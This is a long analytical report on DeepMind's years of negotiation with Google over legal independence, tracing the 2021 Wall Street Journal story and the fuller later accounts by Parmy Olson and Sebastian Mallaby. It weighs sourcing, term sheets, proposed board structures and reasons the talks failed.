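# The Wall Street Journal's 2021 report on DeepMind's failed bid for autonomy from Google, and later accounts

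## What the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021, and the first responses

Google bought DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory based in London, in 2014. For years DeepMind's leaders negotiated with Google over a separate legal structure that would have made the laboratory more independent. On 21 May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google had ended those talks.

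Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. In a 2023 note to staff that DeepMind published, Hassabis recalled that many people in 2010 had considered general AI science fiction, decades away. Google bought DeepMind and was willing to fund the work. Hassabis later told The Verge, a technology news site, that the acquisition agreement provided for DeepMind to keep pursuing general AI. DeepMind had also pushed for an ethics board to govern the use of its technology, and Google promised to set one up. Neither company ever publicly named the board's members. In 2015 Google reorganised under a new holding company, Alphabet, and DeepMind became one of Alphabet's divisions.

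In 2019 Hal Hodson described the ethics board's powers in The Economist's magazine *1843*. According to 9to5Google's summary, *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, Google and DeepMind signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. The agreement kept Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might build, "whenever it may be created". Hodson relied on one unnamed person familiar with the transaction for his account of the contract and its legal force. 9to5Google passed on a rumour that all three founders sat on the board, while Futurism, also summarising Hodson's article, stated as fact that Hassabis and the original team controlled it.

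Whatever force the contract had, it did not stop Google from taking over DeepMind's healthcare division, which DeepMind had started in 2016. Two years later, Google announced Google Health and absorbed the division, giving DeepMind and its partner hospitals little notice. Hodson's sources, who had signed non-disclosure agreements and spoke anonymously, described anger among the staff.

### What Olson reported

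The Journal ran Olson's article in its print edition of 22–23 May under the headline "Google AI Unit Fails to Gain More Autonomy". *Google DeepMind* (2021), a post on the technology blog ArnoldIT, quoted the headline and part of the text. Olson wrote that senior managers at DeepMind had been negotiating "for years" with the parent company for more autonomy and wanted an independent legal structure for their sensitive research, but that Google had called off the talks.

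The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* is the fullest of the early summaries. It reports that DeepMind told its staff "late last month", so in late April 2021, that the talks were over. Google could have made the decision the same week as that announcement or some months before. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, and the newsletter of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy think tank at Georgetown University, conflated the announcement with the decision and dated the decision itself to late April.

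DeepMind's leaders had proposed several ideas to Google, including giving DeepMind the same legal structure as a nonprofit. Singh mentions another, a partial spin-out, which would have made DeepMind a separate company that kept some tie to Google. After a partial spin-out, the parent can still hold a large share of the new company and a claim on its earnings. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so Google would have given up much more under that structure.

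Olson reported that the founders believed AI as powerful as the kind they were researching "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity". This argument is about concentrated power. It does not depend on Google having behaved badly, and it would apply equally to Microsoft or any other single owner, including a DeepMind that answered only to its founders. It also explains why a promise of good conduct from Google would not have satisfied them, since Google would have kept control.

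Google told DeepMind that a nonprofit structure made no sense given how much Google had already invested in the company. The Verge presents this as an objection to the nonprofit idea and does not report what Google thought of a partial spin-out. The objection is much weaker against a spin-out in which Alphabet kept a stake, because Alphabet could still hope to recover its investment. If Google also rejected a partial spin-out, it presumably had another reason.

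Olson also reported that an ethics board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would review DeepMind's future work. In a tweet on the day of publication, she identified the board as the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), reportedly Google's "highest review board". The Verge updated its story that morning to include the name.

The ATRC is easy to confuse with the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a short-lived panel of eight members. Google set up that panel in 2019 to question the company's uses of AI, after a backlash over its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* recounts that Google shut the panel down when one member's social views led to a resignation and pressure from employees. The panel was meant to give outside advice, whereas the ATRC, as Olson described it, was mostly Google's own management,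 even though DeepMind's founders had argued that no single company should be in charge.

### How well the claims are sourced

The Verge quotes one of Olson's attributions, "people familiar with those plans", for the proposal for a nonprofit structure and the founders' reasons for it. The phrase indicates that Olson had more than one source and that they knew about the plans, but not which company they worked for, whether they had sat in the negotiations, or whether they had read a document or heard about it from a colleague. The Verge relies on Olson for the rest of the story, and neither its summary nor CSET's cites a named person at DeepMind or Google confirming any of it. The ATRC's name is a slightly different case, because Olson published it in a personal tweet.

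The claim about what DeepMind told its staff in late April is nonetheless safer than the claims about motives, because many people heard it and DeepMind could easily have corrected a mistake. Only a few people could say why the founders wanted a different structure, and they had an interest in how the founders looked. A wish to keep AGI out of any one company's hands is a flattering reason for wanting to leave. The account of Google's objection is also uncertain. It was reported as something Google had told DeepMind, so it may well have come from people at DeepMind, who may not have known everything Google's executives said to one another.

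The largest omission in Olson's article was the status of the 2014 ethics board. The Verge pointed this out, and treated the ATRC as a separate body. A reader in May 2021 could not tell whether the old board still existed, whether it had ever met, or whether the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement remained in force. The two bodies could in principle have coexisted. In Hodson's account, the 2014 board had control over a future AGI, whereas the ATRC was to review research as DeepMind produced it. A contract about AGI might remain in force for years without being invoked.

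Hodson's account is also hard to reconcile with Olson's. If DeepMind already had a binding contract that gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI, it is not obvious why its leaders would spend years seeking a new legal structure to keep such AI out of a single company's control. The contract may have been weaker than Hodson's source believed. Or it may have been sound but narrow, covering a finished AGI and leaving budgets, products and everything short of AGI with Google, as happened with the health division. Somebody also has to decide when a system counts as AGI, and a company that owns the laboratory, pays its researchers and runs its computers has considerable influence before that decision is made. The 2021 coverage does not establish which explanation is correct. Olson's 2024 book *Supremacy* and Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis both covered the negotiations at greater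 length.

Neither The Verge nor CSET says when the talks began, who at Google ended them, or how close the two sides had come to a deal. Without that last detail, "failed" could mean either that Google dismissed a proposal it never took seriously or that it backed out of one it had half accepted.

### DeepMind's statement

On 24 May, three days after the Journal's report, The Verge added a statement from a DeepMind spokesperson to its story. The spokesperson said DeepMind had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" over the years to find the best way to support its research mission. The company was proud to be carrying out that mission, the spokesperson said, "while continuing to have both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

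The spokesperson thus confirmed on the record that discussions about DeepMind's structure had gone on for years, but in milder terms than Olson's. Olson described a negotiation, which can end with one side refusing the other. Saying that possibilities were "discussed and explored" does not imply that DeepMind lost anything when the talks stopped.

The statement's phrase "within the Alphabet group" might just describe a partial spin-out in which Alphabet remained the main owner. It is much harder to apply to a structure meant to keep powerful AI out of the control of any single corporation. The spokesperson was either describing only the more modest options or quietly disputing Olson's account of what the founders wanted. I would guess that whoever drafted the statement was content to leave both readings open.

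Olson had not raised the question of whether DeepMind had operational autonomy. DeepMind could have had it in May 2021, as the spokesperson said, and all of Olson's claims could still be true. A laboratory can choose its own projects and hire its own researchers while its parent owns all of it, but the parent can also take that freedom back. Legal independence would have prevented Alphabet from doing that.

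The spokesperson's statement does not mention the announcement to staff, the nonprofit proposal, Google's objection about money, the ATRC or the board of 2014. It also contains no denial. This is some evidence that the report was accurate, since DeepMind had three days to point out an error and did not, but companies often decline to engage with anonymous claims, whether true or false. The Verge published no separate comment from Google.

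### How others read and retold the story

The Verge saw the outcome mainly as a matter of money. DeepMind's losses had reached £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, the latest year for which it had filed accounts. Earlier news stories had described pressure on DeepMind to commercialise its research, some of which had been applied to Android's battery life and the energy costs of Google's data centres, with unclear financial benefit. The Verge concluded that Google could not give DeepMind anything like nonprofit status if Google wanted a return. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind's Autonomy Bid* gives the 2014 purchase price as $600 million, which is less than DeepMind lost in 2019 alone.

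This reading fits the objection that Olson reported, but the same figure also suggests how much DeepMind depended on Google's money. CSET remarked in its 27 May newsletter that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might not have been possible without a parent able to cover hundreds of millions in losses. To leave, a laboratory with such losses would need another backer, or a promise from its old owner to keep paying after giving up control. Neither The Verge nor CSET reports who was supposed to fund an independent DeepMind.

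Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) suggested that Google "presumably" wanted control of the technology, and noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called AI key to the company's future. This is a reasonable guess, and it fits with the financial explanation, because the billions that Alphabet had invested were worth little to it without the right to use the results. ArnoldIT mocked the dispute as an arm-wrestling match between two high-school science clubs.

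Some details changed when Analytics India Magazine covered the story. Olson's "for years" became "two years", which would put the start of the talks in 2019, five years after the sale. The magazine also reported that the founders argued DeepMind "must" have a nonprofit's legal structure, which Olson had described as one suggestion among several.

A more consequential change appears in *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field by two investors. Hogarth and Benaich (2021) wrote that October that oversight of DeepMind had "shifted" from an independent DeepMind ethics board to the ATRC. The Verge had been more careful, reporting that the ATRC would oversee future work and that the older board's status was unknown. "Shifted" implies that Google replaced the 2014 board with the ATRC, which is an inference. Nobody outside could check whether the 2014 board was "independent", because its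 membership was secret.

Hogarth and Benaich usefully placed the episode under AI governance, directly before their discussion of Anthropic, an AI laboratory that former OpenAI researchers had just founded. Anthropic had registered as a public benefit corporation, and it planned to give a committee with no ties to the company or its backers the final say over who sat on its board. Its founders were writing protections against commercial pressure into a new company, while DeepMind's founders had tried to persuade Google, which already owned their company, to give up some control.

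Reactions from AI researchers that date from 2021 are hard to find, as are threads from that year on Hacker News or on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites where people discuss the risks of advanced AI. The story came up on LessWrong in 2023, in the discussion of *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, a post about DeepMind's merger with Google's other main AI group. The thread quotes The Verge's report of the nonprofit proposal. One participant thought Hassabis's letter announcing the merger read like the work of someone "forced to fall in line", but allowed that this might be reading too much into the letter's tone.

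## Olson's fuller account in Supremacy

Olson, by then a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, returned to the failed talks in her 2024 book, *Supremacy: AI, ChatGPT, and the Race That Will Change the World*. The book is about the rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and about the men who run them, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman.

Olson argues in *Supremacy* that both men at first believed a technology giant such as Google or Microsoft should not have full control of very powerful AI, because it would put profit first. Both then found that only such companies could pay for the work, and they gave up the control they had meant to keep. Olson compares them to Thomas Edison and George Westinghouse, who fought over how to supply electricity until a third party, General Electric, prevailed. According to the publisher's blurb, which the library service Hoopla reprints, Microsoft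 and Google handed over huge sums "in exchange for the most powerful seats at the table".

Google's money also helped Hassabis compete with Altman for researchers. According to Olson's *Battle to Win the AI Race*, Outlook Business's extract from her book, Hassabis could offer them far more cash than Altman could, plus Google stock, and was known to remind OpenAI's leaders of this by email.

According to a note at the back of the book, Olson herself interviewed the people she quotes in the present tense, including Hassabis and Altman. Most of the others appear as former employees or people familiar with the subject, and they stayed anonymous for fear of repercussions. Olson also thanks former staff of both laboratories, including senior executives. The book therefore draws on a broader range of sources than the news report, but its account of the deal's terms still depends on unnamed people.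 At least some of them knew the agreements themselves, which makes them better sources than people who knew only of "plans".

### Google's offers

Summaries of the 2021 article describe DeepMind's leaders asking for autonomy and Google refusing. In *Supremacy*, Google's executives make the first offer. More than two years after the acquisition, they told the founders that DeepMind could become an "Alphabet company", a semi-independent business within the holding company with its own profit and loss accounts. Olson told the podcast Keen On America in November 2024 that the offer grew out of the Alphabet reorganisation, which had let units such as Waymo and the life sciences group Verily spin out.

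The founders took the offer seriously. Suleyman wanted to prove that DeepMind could stand on its own, and set up a division called Applied to find uses for its research in healthcare, energy and robotics. A separate team of about twenty researchers improved YouTube's recommendations and Google's advert targeting. A person familiar with the contracts told Olson that Google had agreed to give DeepMind half the money from such improvements. Hundreds of other researchers kept working towards AGI.

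Google then withdrew the offer because AI had become too important to its business for DeepMind to leave on those terms. As a compromise, Google's executives proposed a partial spin-out in which DeepMind would have its own board of trustees to oversee the development of superintelligent AI, and Alphabet would keep part of the ownership. In the book this is Google's idea, but Singh, summarising the 2021 article, had listed a partial spin-out among the ideas of DeepMind's leadership.

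Google's executives also signed a term sheet promising an independent DeepMind $15 billion over ten years, according to a person familiar with the document cited by Olson (2025) in *Dominavimas*, the book's Lithuanian edition. A term sheet sets out the main terms of a deal before the final contracts, and this one was not legally binding. Hassabis repeatedly told colleagues that Sundar Pichai, later Alphabet's chief executive, had signed it.

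Olson told Keen On America that she learned of the term sheet through her reporting for the book, so it is new. It is also the book's most important addition because, by her account, Google had agreed in principle to let DeepMind leave and to keep funding it.

### The global interest company

Once they had the term sheet, Hassabis and Suleyman hired investment bankers and asked two London law firms to draw up plans. They wanted an operating board for daily business, with seats split equally among DeepMind, Alphabet and independent members. Above all, they wanted a separate board of six trustees.

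The trustees would be fully independent and would hold DeepMind to its social and ethical mission. DeepMind would publish their names and decisions, whereas the members of the 2014 ethics board were anonymous. According to Olson, the founders approached Barack Obama, as well as a former US vice president and a former CIA director, and a well-informed source told her that several of those approached had accepted. In the podcast interview, she named Al Gore as well as Obama.

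The founders called their proposed organisation a global interest company, a legal form that did not exist. They pictured something like an arm of the United Nations that would manage AI openly and for everyone's benefit. Alphabet would get an exclusive licence to use DeepMind's advances to improve Google's search business, while DeepMind would put most of its money, staff and research into social aims such as developing drugs, improving healthcare and slowing climate change. Summaries of the 2021 article mention a nonprofit-style structure but not this name, the trustees or the licence.

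The licence was supposed to reconcile the two sides by letting Google keep the commercial benefit of the research but not the power to direct it. The licence also had to state what Google could not do with the technology, and Olson found the plan weak on this point. The founders had not settled clear limits on the use of their AI in weapons or worked out how to make such limits binding.

### What the founders told their staff

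A few weeks after AlphaGo's 2017 match in China against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, the founders took the whole company, more than three hundred people, to a hotel and conference centre in a remote part of Scotland. Hassabis and Suleyman announced there that DeepMind would become a global interest company. It would be a nonprofit in which Google held some of the shares, and would operate like the United Nations or the Gates Foundation. They gave a date by which the separation would be complete.

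People who were there told Olson that the staff were delighted, because they could keep a technology company's pay and perks while working on the world's biggest problems.

The founders told staff to keep the project secret, even from one another in the office. Managers sometimes asked them to use a code name such as "watermelon", or to discuss it only on encrypted apps such as Signal, and some advised against mentioning it in Gmail, which Google runs. The 2021 summaries don't mention the retreat or the code name, so either these details are new or nobody thought them worth repeating at the time.

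Hassabis and other managers kept saying the separation was six months away. Each time, six months passed without it, and the engineers began to doubt it would ever happen.

They had doubts about the substance too. Suleyman wanted the new rules for working with Google to be legally binding, but neither he nor the other managers could explain how that would work. Nobody had a clear answer, for example, on whether DeepMind could sue if Google later decided to put DeepMind's AI to military use. Managers asked employees to draft guidelines that would forbid using the technology to violate human rights or for "bad" purposes in general, but nobody could say exactly what counted as bad.

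Olson asks whether the founders wanted to prevent misuse of their technology or simply to keep control of it, but she does not settle the question. Some employees suspected the founders naively hoped to build AGI with Google's money while denying Google any say over it. When DeepMind had almost a thousand employees, fewer than a dozen worked on ethics, and only two of those, both with doctorates, did academic research on the subject. The company's leaders told Wired that the ethics team would grow to twenty-five within a year. It reached about fifteen, and a former manager blamed the shortfall on the leaders' preoccupation with leaving Google.

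However, the founders had turned down a higher bid from Facebook before selling to Google, because Facebook would not accept an ethics board. A small ethics team is poor evidence that they were insincere, since they may have expected the right legal structure to provide most of the ethical oversight.

DeepMind's one experience of independent oversight was discouraging. Suleyman appointed eight outsiders to scrutinise the company's health projects four times a year. He wanted them free to criticise DeepMind in public, so he did not make them sign confidentiality agreements, but as a result they often knew too little about its work. Their decisions were not binding, and the panel ended when Google took over the health division. Olson writes that Hassabis appeared to doubt whether independent ethics boards were practical, including the one he and Suleyman had planned for DeepMind.

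### The company limited by guarantee

The founders finally settled on a company limited by guarantee, a British form that charities and clubs commonly use. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises a small sum towards its debts if it fails. It can still employ people, sell things and sign contracts. Olson notes that the form would have let DeepMind combine business, scientific discovery and altruism.

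The structure had an obvious attraction for people who did not want one corporation to control AGI. The company would have no shares, so Alphabet could not hold a majority and nobody could later buy one. DeepMind also planned for the company to pay no dividends, so its directors would have no investors waiting for a share of the profits. Another advantage was that this type of company already existed in law, unlike a global interest company.

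The members of such a company normally appoint its directors, so the form alone would not have made DeepMind independent, and much would have depended on who the members were. The form is also hard to reconcile with what the founders told staff in Scotland, which was that Google would own some of the shares. Without shares, Alphabet's return would have had to come mainly from the licence, which helps explain Google's objection to a nonprofit structure.

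Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft at different points in Olson's account, saw the lawyers' drafts and tried to talk the founders out of the conversion, which he considered complicated, unrealistic and unprecedented. He warned them that their interests and Google's differed, and that they were spending hundreds of hours on a plan Google might never approve. He also thought they did not need a nonprofit to make AI safe, because they could carry out their mission through Google.

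### The end of the talks

On a video call in April 2021, Hassabis told staff that an ethics board would oversee the safe development of DeepMind's AI and that Google had ended every plan for DeepMind to become a separate legal entity. One engineer messaged a colleague that Hassabis was announcing the outcome of the negotiations and that they had got nothing.

The 2021 report also described the call and both announcements, but in that version Google executives made up most of the board. In the book they make up all of it, with nobody from DeepMind. Olson does not explain the change, which might reflect better information or a looser retelling.

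Hassabis presented the outcome to staff as good news, saying that DeepMind would have the funding it needed to bring AGI closer and could still work independently. Everyone would get a DeepMind email address in place of a Google one. According to Olson, the employees stared blankly at their screens. The public figures who had agreed to serve as directors also had to be told that the project was over.

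Olson was less exact in the podcast interview than in the book. She called the planned company a "general interest corporation" and was unsure whether the meeting took place in 2020 or 2021, so the book is the safer guide on these points. Asked about the sale to Google, she also said that the ethics board Google had agreed to "never actually happened". If that is true of the powerful board Hodson described, the founders had good reason to look for another safeguard.

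### Why the bid failed

Olson's main explanation is structural. She told Keen On America that "the force of gravity around big tech companies is so strong" that Hassabis's and Altman's ideals and efforts at governance fell apart, and that she did not think either man had bad intentions.

After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol, Google's executives hoped to use the program to get back into the Chinese market. They failed, but AlphaGo had shown Alphabet how valuable DeepMind was, which made Alphabet more reluctant to give it up.

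Hassabis also lost his protector, Google co-founder Larry Page, who withdrew from public view and resigned as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019. Page shared Hassabis's interest in AGI, and when Pichai pressed DeepMind to do more for Google, Hassabis used to go over Pichai's head to Page. Pichai, who succeeded Page, wanted AI to strengthen search and advertising. In the interview, Olson said she did not know which executive told Hassabis that the spin-out would not happen, but assumed it was Pichai.

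A former senior manager at DeepMind gave Olson a harsher explanation, saying that Google had spent five years suffocating the company, letting it grow and become more dependent while stringing its founders along. Olson writes that by the end, hardly anyone at DeepMind doubted that Google had misled them, perhaps from the start.

The non-binding term sheet and the repeated delays fit that charge. They also fit a company that made an offer in good faith under Page and lost interest under Pichai, although Pichai's reported signature counts against dividing the two periods so clearly. Google's executives had already withdrawn one offer because AI had become more valuable to them, and they may have done so again for the same reason. Olson's account does not show what they intended when they signed.

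Shane Legg told Olson on the record, about the later merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, "Instead of becoming a bit more independent, we became integral to Google itself." He did not accuse Google of anything. Nevil Gibson quotes the remark in his NBR review, *The two men who created artificial intelligence*, which accepts Olson's thesis that neither founder wanted to join big tech but both needed its capital. Publishers Weekly's review, *Supremacy*, also describes the two men as following a similar path. Olson's book won the Financial Times and Schroders prize for the best business book of the year.

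The criticism concerned other parts of the book. Andrew Keen, the podcast's host, told Olson that reviewers at the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal thought she had not addressed the ethical questions about AI. Olson disagreed and pointed to a section on ethics research in the middle of the book and to its last quarter, which she called "almost like a polemic". She said other readers had found her too kind to the founders.

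Olson is unsure that independence would have worked. OpenAI had the kind of board that DeepMind's founders wanted, one whose only duty was to ensure the company built AGI for humanity's benefit. That board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was soon back in charge, and OpenAI was closer to Microsoft than before.

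## Mallaby's 2026 account of the negotiations

Olson's two accounts are vague about the order of events. Sebastian Mallaby dates the events in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), his biography of Hassabis. His chapter on the negotiations is titled "Project Mario", after DeepMind's code name for them. The magazine *Colossus* published a long extract.

Mallaby, a former Economist and Washington Post journalist, pitched the book to Hassabis in early November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, he said he had spent thirty to thirty-five hours with Hassabis and had spoken to about a hundred other people over nearly four years. They included Suleyman, who has since fallen out with Hassabis. For the negotiations, Mallaby could also draw on DeepMind documents and advisers to the founders.

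Tian Pan, a software engineer, has published a chapter-by-chapter summary, also titled *The Infinity Machine*, which gives many of the dates and figures. Pan combines the book with other sources, so a detail found only in the summary is less certain than one in Mallaby's own extract.

### Google suggests a spin-out

The talks grew out of a failed attempt at oversight. In August 2015 DeepMind's safety board met at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. According to Pan, the meeting broke down when Musk and Larry Page quarrelled, and it ended without agreement. Later that year Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival. *Book review*, a review of the biography on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which Hassabis is angry that Musk and Reid Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans at SpaceX and then used them against him.

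It is unclear whether the SpaceX meeting was a meeting of the ethics board that Google had promised at the time of the sale. Millicosm's *Book Review* treats it as a meeting of the oversight committee Hassabis had bargained for. Pan writes that the promised board never functioned and gives January 2016 as the deadline for convening it, which would make the SpaceX meeting an informal forerunner. Olson's remark that the board "never actually happened" is close to the truth on either reading, since the board met at most once, and that meeting was bad-tempered.

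Suleyman concluded that informal arrangements would never work and that DeepMind needed legal independence. During the Alphabet reorganisation, Don Harrison, Google's head of mergers and acquisitions, suggested to the founders that DeepMind could become one of the new semi-independent "bets". Google's suggestion included a board of three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

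A majority on the nine-member board would have required five votes, so neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could have won a contested vote without two of the three independents, and Alphabet could have lost one by six to three. Much would therefore have depended on who chose the independents. The founders had just watched two of the outsiders they had invited help to set up a competitor.

Hassabis took the proposal to Page, who ran Alphabet and had championed the purchase of DeepMind. They met four or five times in early 2016, and by the summer the two sides had a term sheet. According to Pan, it set out the board and a licence for Alphabet to use DeepMind's technology, under the global interest company structure that Olson had already described.

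### Pichai's objection

On 21 November 2016 David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, came to London. He told the founders that everyone shared the same aims on safety but that there were "concerns" about the spin-out, and he offered a vaguer arrangement instead. Four days later Hassabis and Suleyman spoke by phone to Sundar Pichai, who ran Google but not yet Alphabet. Pichai told them that AI had become central to Google's own products and was no longer the sort of long-shot project that Alphabet could spin out.

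This reason was missing from the 2021 coverage, and it rules out a partial spin-out as well as a nonprofit. A licence would have let Google use what DeepMind had already invented, but the 3-3-3 board would have decided what DeepMind worked on next. Google could have been outvoted on a technology that its search, cloud and voice assistant businesses were coming to rely on. This supports Fudzilla's 2021 guess that Google wanted control.

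Pichai's position was not unreasonable, since the founders were asking Google to keep paying for a laboratory it could no longer direct. But they could fairly reply that Google itself had raised the idea and let them negotiate for a year.

### The plan to leave

To put pressure on Google, the founders then planned to collect $5 billion in pledges from outside investors and threaten to leave with their staff if Google refused to let DeepMind go.

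In January 2017 Suleyman met Hoffman at an AI safety conference at Asilomar, California. Hoffman agreed on the spot to commit more than a quarter of his net worth, over $1 billion. Pan says this was a hundred times his pledge to OpenAI. "This technology shouldn't be used to entrench a monopoly," Hoffman said. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* also reports the pledge, drawing on Mallaby's book.

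Hoffman's pledge was large for one person but would not have covered DeepMind's costs for long. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million on revenue of £266 million, nearly all of it from Google. An independent DeepMind would have had to replace both sums, about £743 million or roughly $1 billion a year. At that rate, Hoffman's money would have lasted about a year and the full $5 billion about five. DeepMind was smaller and spent less in 2017, but its costs were rising, and Alphabet waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt to it in 2019.

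Hassabis also sought to raise money by quietly putting about twenty researchers to work on beating the financial markets, with the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies as the target. DeepMind explored a collaboration with the asset manager BlackRock as well. Google had not approved the project and, according to Pan, was alarmed by the regulatory risk when it found out. The project earned nothing, and DeepMind quietly disbanded the team. Olson's account of the talks mentions none of this.

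The threat to leave was weak for reasons that more money would not have fixed. DeepMind's employment terms made a mass departure difficult, and Google owned the intellectual property. Anyone who left would have had to start again without Google's computers or the code and research they had spent years producing. According to the *Book review* on LessWrong, Hassabis had chosen Google as the buyer mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

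Google would have been hurt too, because much of what it had bought was the researchers themselves. The same reviewer points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money as independent laboratories, though with difficulty. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, so a new laboratory could succeed without the property of its founders' old employer. But they left several years later, when investors had seen much more of what AI could do. In early 2017 the DeepMind founders had one firm pledge, which covered a fifth of their target.

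### Aviemore and the second term sheet

Pichai proposed splitting DeepMind in two. Its applied work would go back into Google under Suleyman, while Hassabis would run a semi-independent AGI research unit with a new board. Suleyman told his deputies to get ready to move to California.

In June 2017 DeepMind flew about 500 staff by chartered jet to Aviemore, a resort in the Scottish Highlands. On stage, Suleyman showed a slide headed "DeepMind: A Global Interest Company", in which DeepMind's only connection to Google was a dotted line representing the technology licence. He presented the plan as settled.

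Ten days later, Google sent back the negotiating documents heavily marked up. Pichai had not approved what the staff had been told. The move to California was cancelled, and Suleyman had to go back to the staff and retract the announcement.

The founders may have believed that only the paperwork remained. They may also have hoped that a public promise to 500 employees would be awkward for Google to break. If so, it was a poor gamble, since Google could reject the documents without speaking to DeepMind's staff, and the founders had to explain the rejection to them.

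The talks continued after Aviemore. In 2018 the two sides had another term sheet, with $15 billion for DeepMind over ten years, according to the *Colossus* extract, but it collapsed that April.

The $15 billion would have given DeepMind $1.5 billion a year for ten years, one and a half times what it spent in 2019. That would have answered the obvious objection to independence, that nobody but Google could pay for it. But at the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby said that leaked documents suggested OpenAI would need $660 billion before it broke even in 2030. Even with $15 billion from a deal struck in 2018, DeepMind might have had to go back to Google, or to another large company, well before the ten years were up.

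Suleyman went on leave in August 2019 after complaints about his management, and that December he announced that he was leaving DeepMind. He had been the most eager of its leaders to bind Google to an ethics and safety board. Hassabis carried on without him, and later doubted that such structures were the way to make AI safe.

### Where Mallaby and Olson differ

Mallaby agrees with Olson's book that Google raised the spin-out first, contrary to the 2021 summaries. He also names the executive who raised it, which makes the claim easier to check, but he could have read Olson, so the two accounts may not be fully independent. The 2021 version was probably more incomplete than wrong. Google offered DeepMind a place among Alphabet's semi-independent companies, and the founders turned the offer into a demand for an organisation that Google would not control.

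The two books describe much the same structure, including the company limited by guarantee and the exclusive licence for Alphabet. But Pan's summary of Mallaby does not mention the six independent trustees whom Olson places above the board. The trustees may belong to a later draft, or Mallaby may have thought the 3-3-3 board mattered more because Google had agreed to it.

Olson describes one term sheet, while Mallaby describes two. *Supremacy* puts Google's promise of $15 billion before the announcement in Scotland. Mallaby dates the term sheet that preceded Scotland to 2016 and the $15 billion to 2018, about a year after the retreat. Olson's sources may well have conflated the two documents, an easy mistake when recalling several years of intermittent negotiation. Mallaby's order is more credible because he gives documents and dates to support it.

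In Mallaby's chronology, Page still ran Alphabet when Pichai objected in 2016 and when the second deal collapsed in 2018, so a change of heart after Page's departure cannot explain the failure. The LessWrong reviewer gives a better explanation, which is that Google's founders understood where AI was heading but were not active enough in the company to offset Pichai. Mallaby's dates also make it harder to say that Google simply changed its mind once, because it came back in 2018 with a large sum of money, more than a year after telling DeepMind's founders that AI was too important to let go. This might have been a sincere attempt at a compromise or, as the former manager quoted by Olson believed, a way of keeping DeepMind's founders talking.

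The oddest disagreement between the books is about Hoffman. In Olson's he tries to talk the founders out of the plan, while in Mallaby's he offers to pay for it. Both accounts could be true if Hoffman liked the aim in January 2017 but was put off by the lawyers' drafts, or if he was willing to pay for a new company but doubted that Google would ever release DeepMind.

Olson's and Pan's accounts of Scotland also differ. Olson's sources recall a smaller, delighted audience, while Pan says the staff were stunned. More importantly, Olson says managers kept promising for years afterwards that the separation was six months away, while Pan says Suleyman retracted the announcement within weeks. Most likely, Suleyman withdrew the particular plan he had shown at Aviemore and managers went on promising some other form of independence, which the 2018 term sheet would have given them reason to do.

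### When the talks ended

The *Colossus* extract stops in 2019, two years before Hassabis told staff that the talks were over. It is unclear what, if anything, the two sides were still negotiating in between.

The full book does not obviously fill the gap. Its table of contents lists only one chapter on Project Mario, followed by "Fermat for biology", about protein folding. Pan's summary of "Project Mario" ends with the staff meeting of April 2021, but that date may have come from Olson's first report, which had already made it public. Pan also says that the project took three years, which does not fit a start in 2015 and an end in 2021. Axios, citing the book, also reports that lawyers and bankers worked for three years to get Google to let DeepMind go. Three years after the Alphabet reorganisation would be 2018, when the second term sheet collapsed.

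The serious bargaining was probably over by then, or soon after. The last deal that included money had fallen through three years before the April 2021 announcement. The managers' promises in Olson's account suggest that some hope remained, and lawyers may have kept working on a more modest version of the plan. If Hassabis knew in 2018 or 2019 that Google would not agree, he waited a long time to say so.

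### How close Mallaby was to Hassabis

Mallaby is open about liking Hassabis. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, he told the podcaster Tim Ferriss, "I love it and I love Demis," where "it" meant AI. Mallaby and Hassabis appeared together at an Intelligence Squared event in London, which Fortune (2026) covered in April. The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man*, an otherwise warm review, suggests that Mallaby became "a little too close" to Hassabis during their interviews in a North London pub. The Wire praises the book's honesty.

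Hassabis read the draft before publication. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had let Hassabis comment without promising "to change a comma", and that they then had a long and frank discussion. He said Hassabis had not liked his writing about the attempts to leave Google.

The chapter is more credible because it includes the secret trading project, the retracted announcement at Aviemore, and the founders' plan to threaten their own employer with a walkout. Hassabis had most reason to resist these parts of the account, and an author who wanted to please him would have left them out.

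The risk is greater with motives. The LessWrong reviewer could not tell whether a passage about competition with China gave Mallaby's own view or only Hassabis's. The passage about SpaceX has the same problem. It begins with Hassabis's anger, then states as fact that Musk and Hoffman had used what they heard "to double-cross him". Musk and Hoffman would presumably describe the founding of OpenAI differently.

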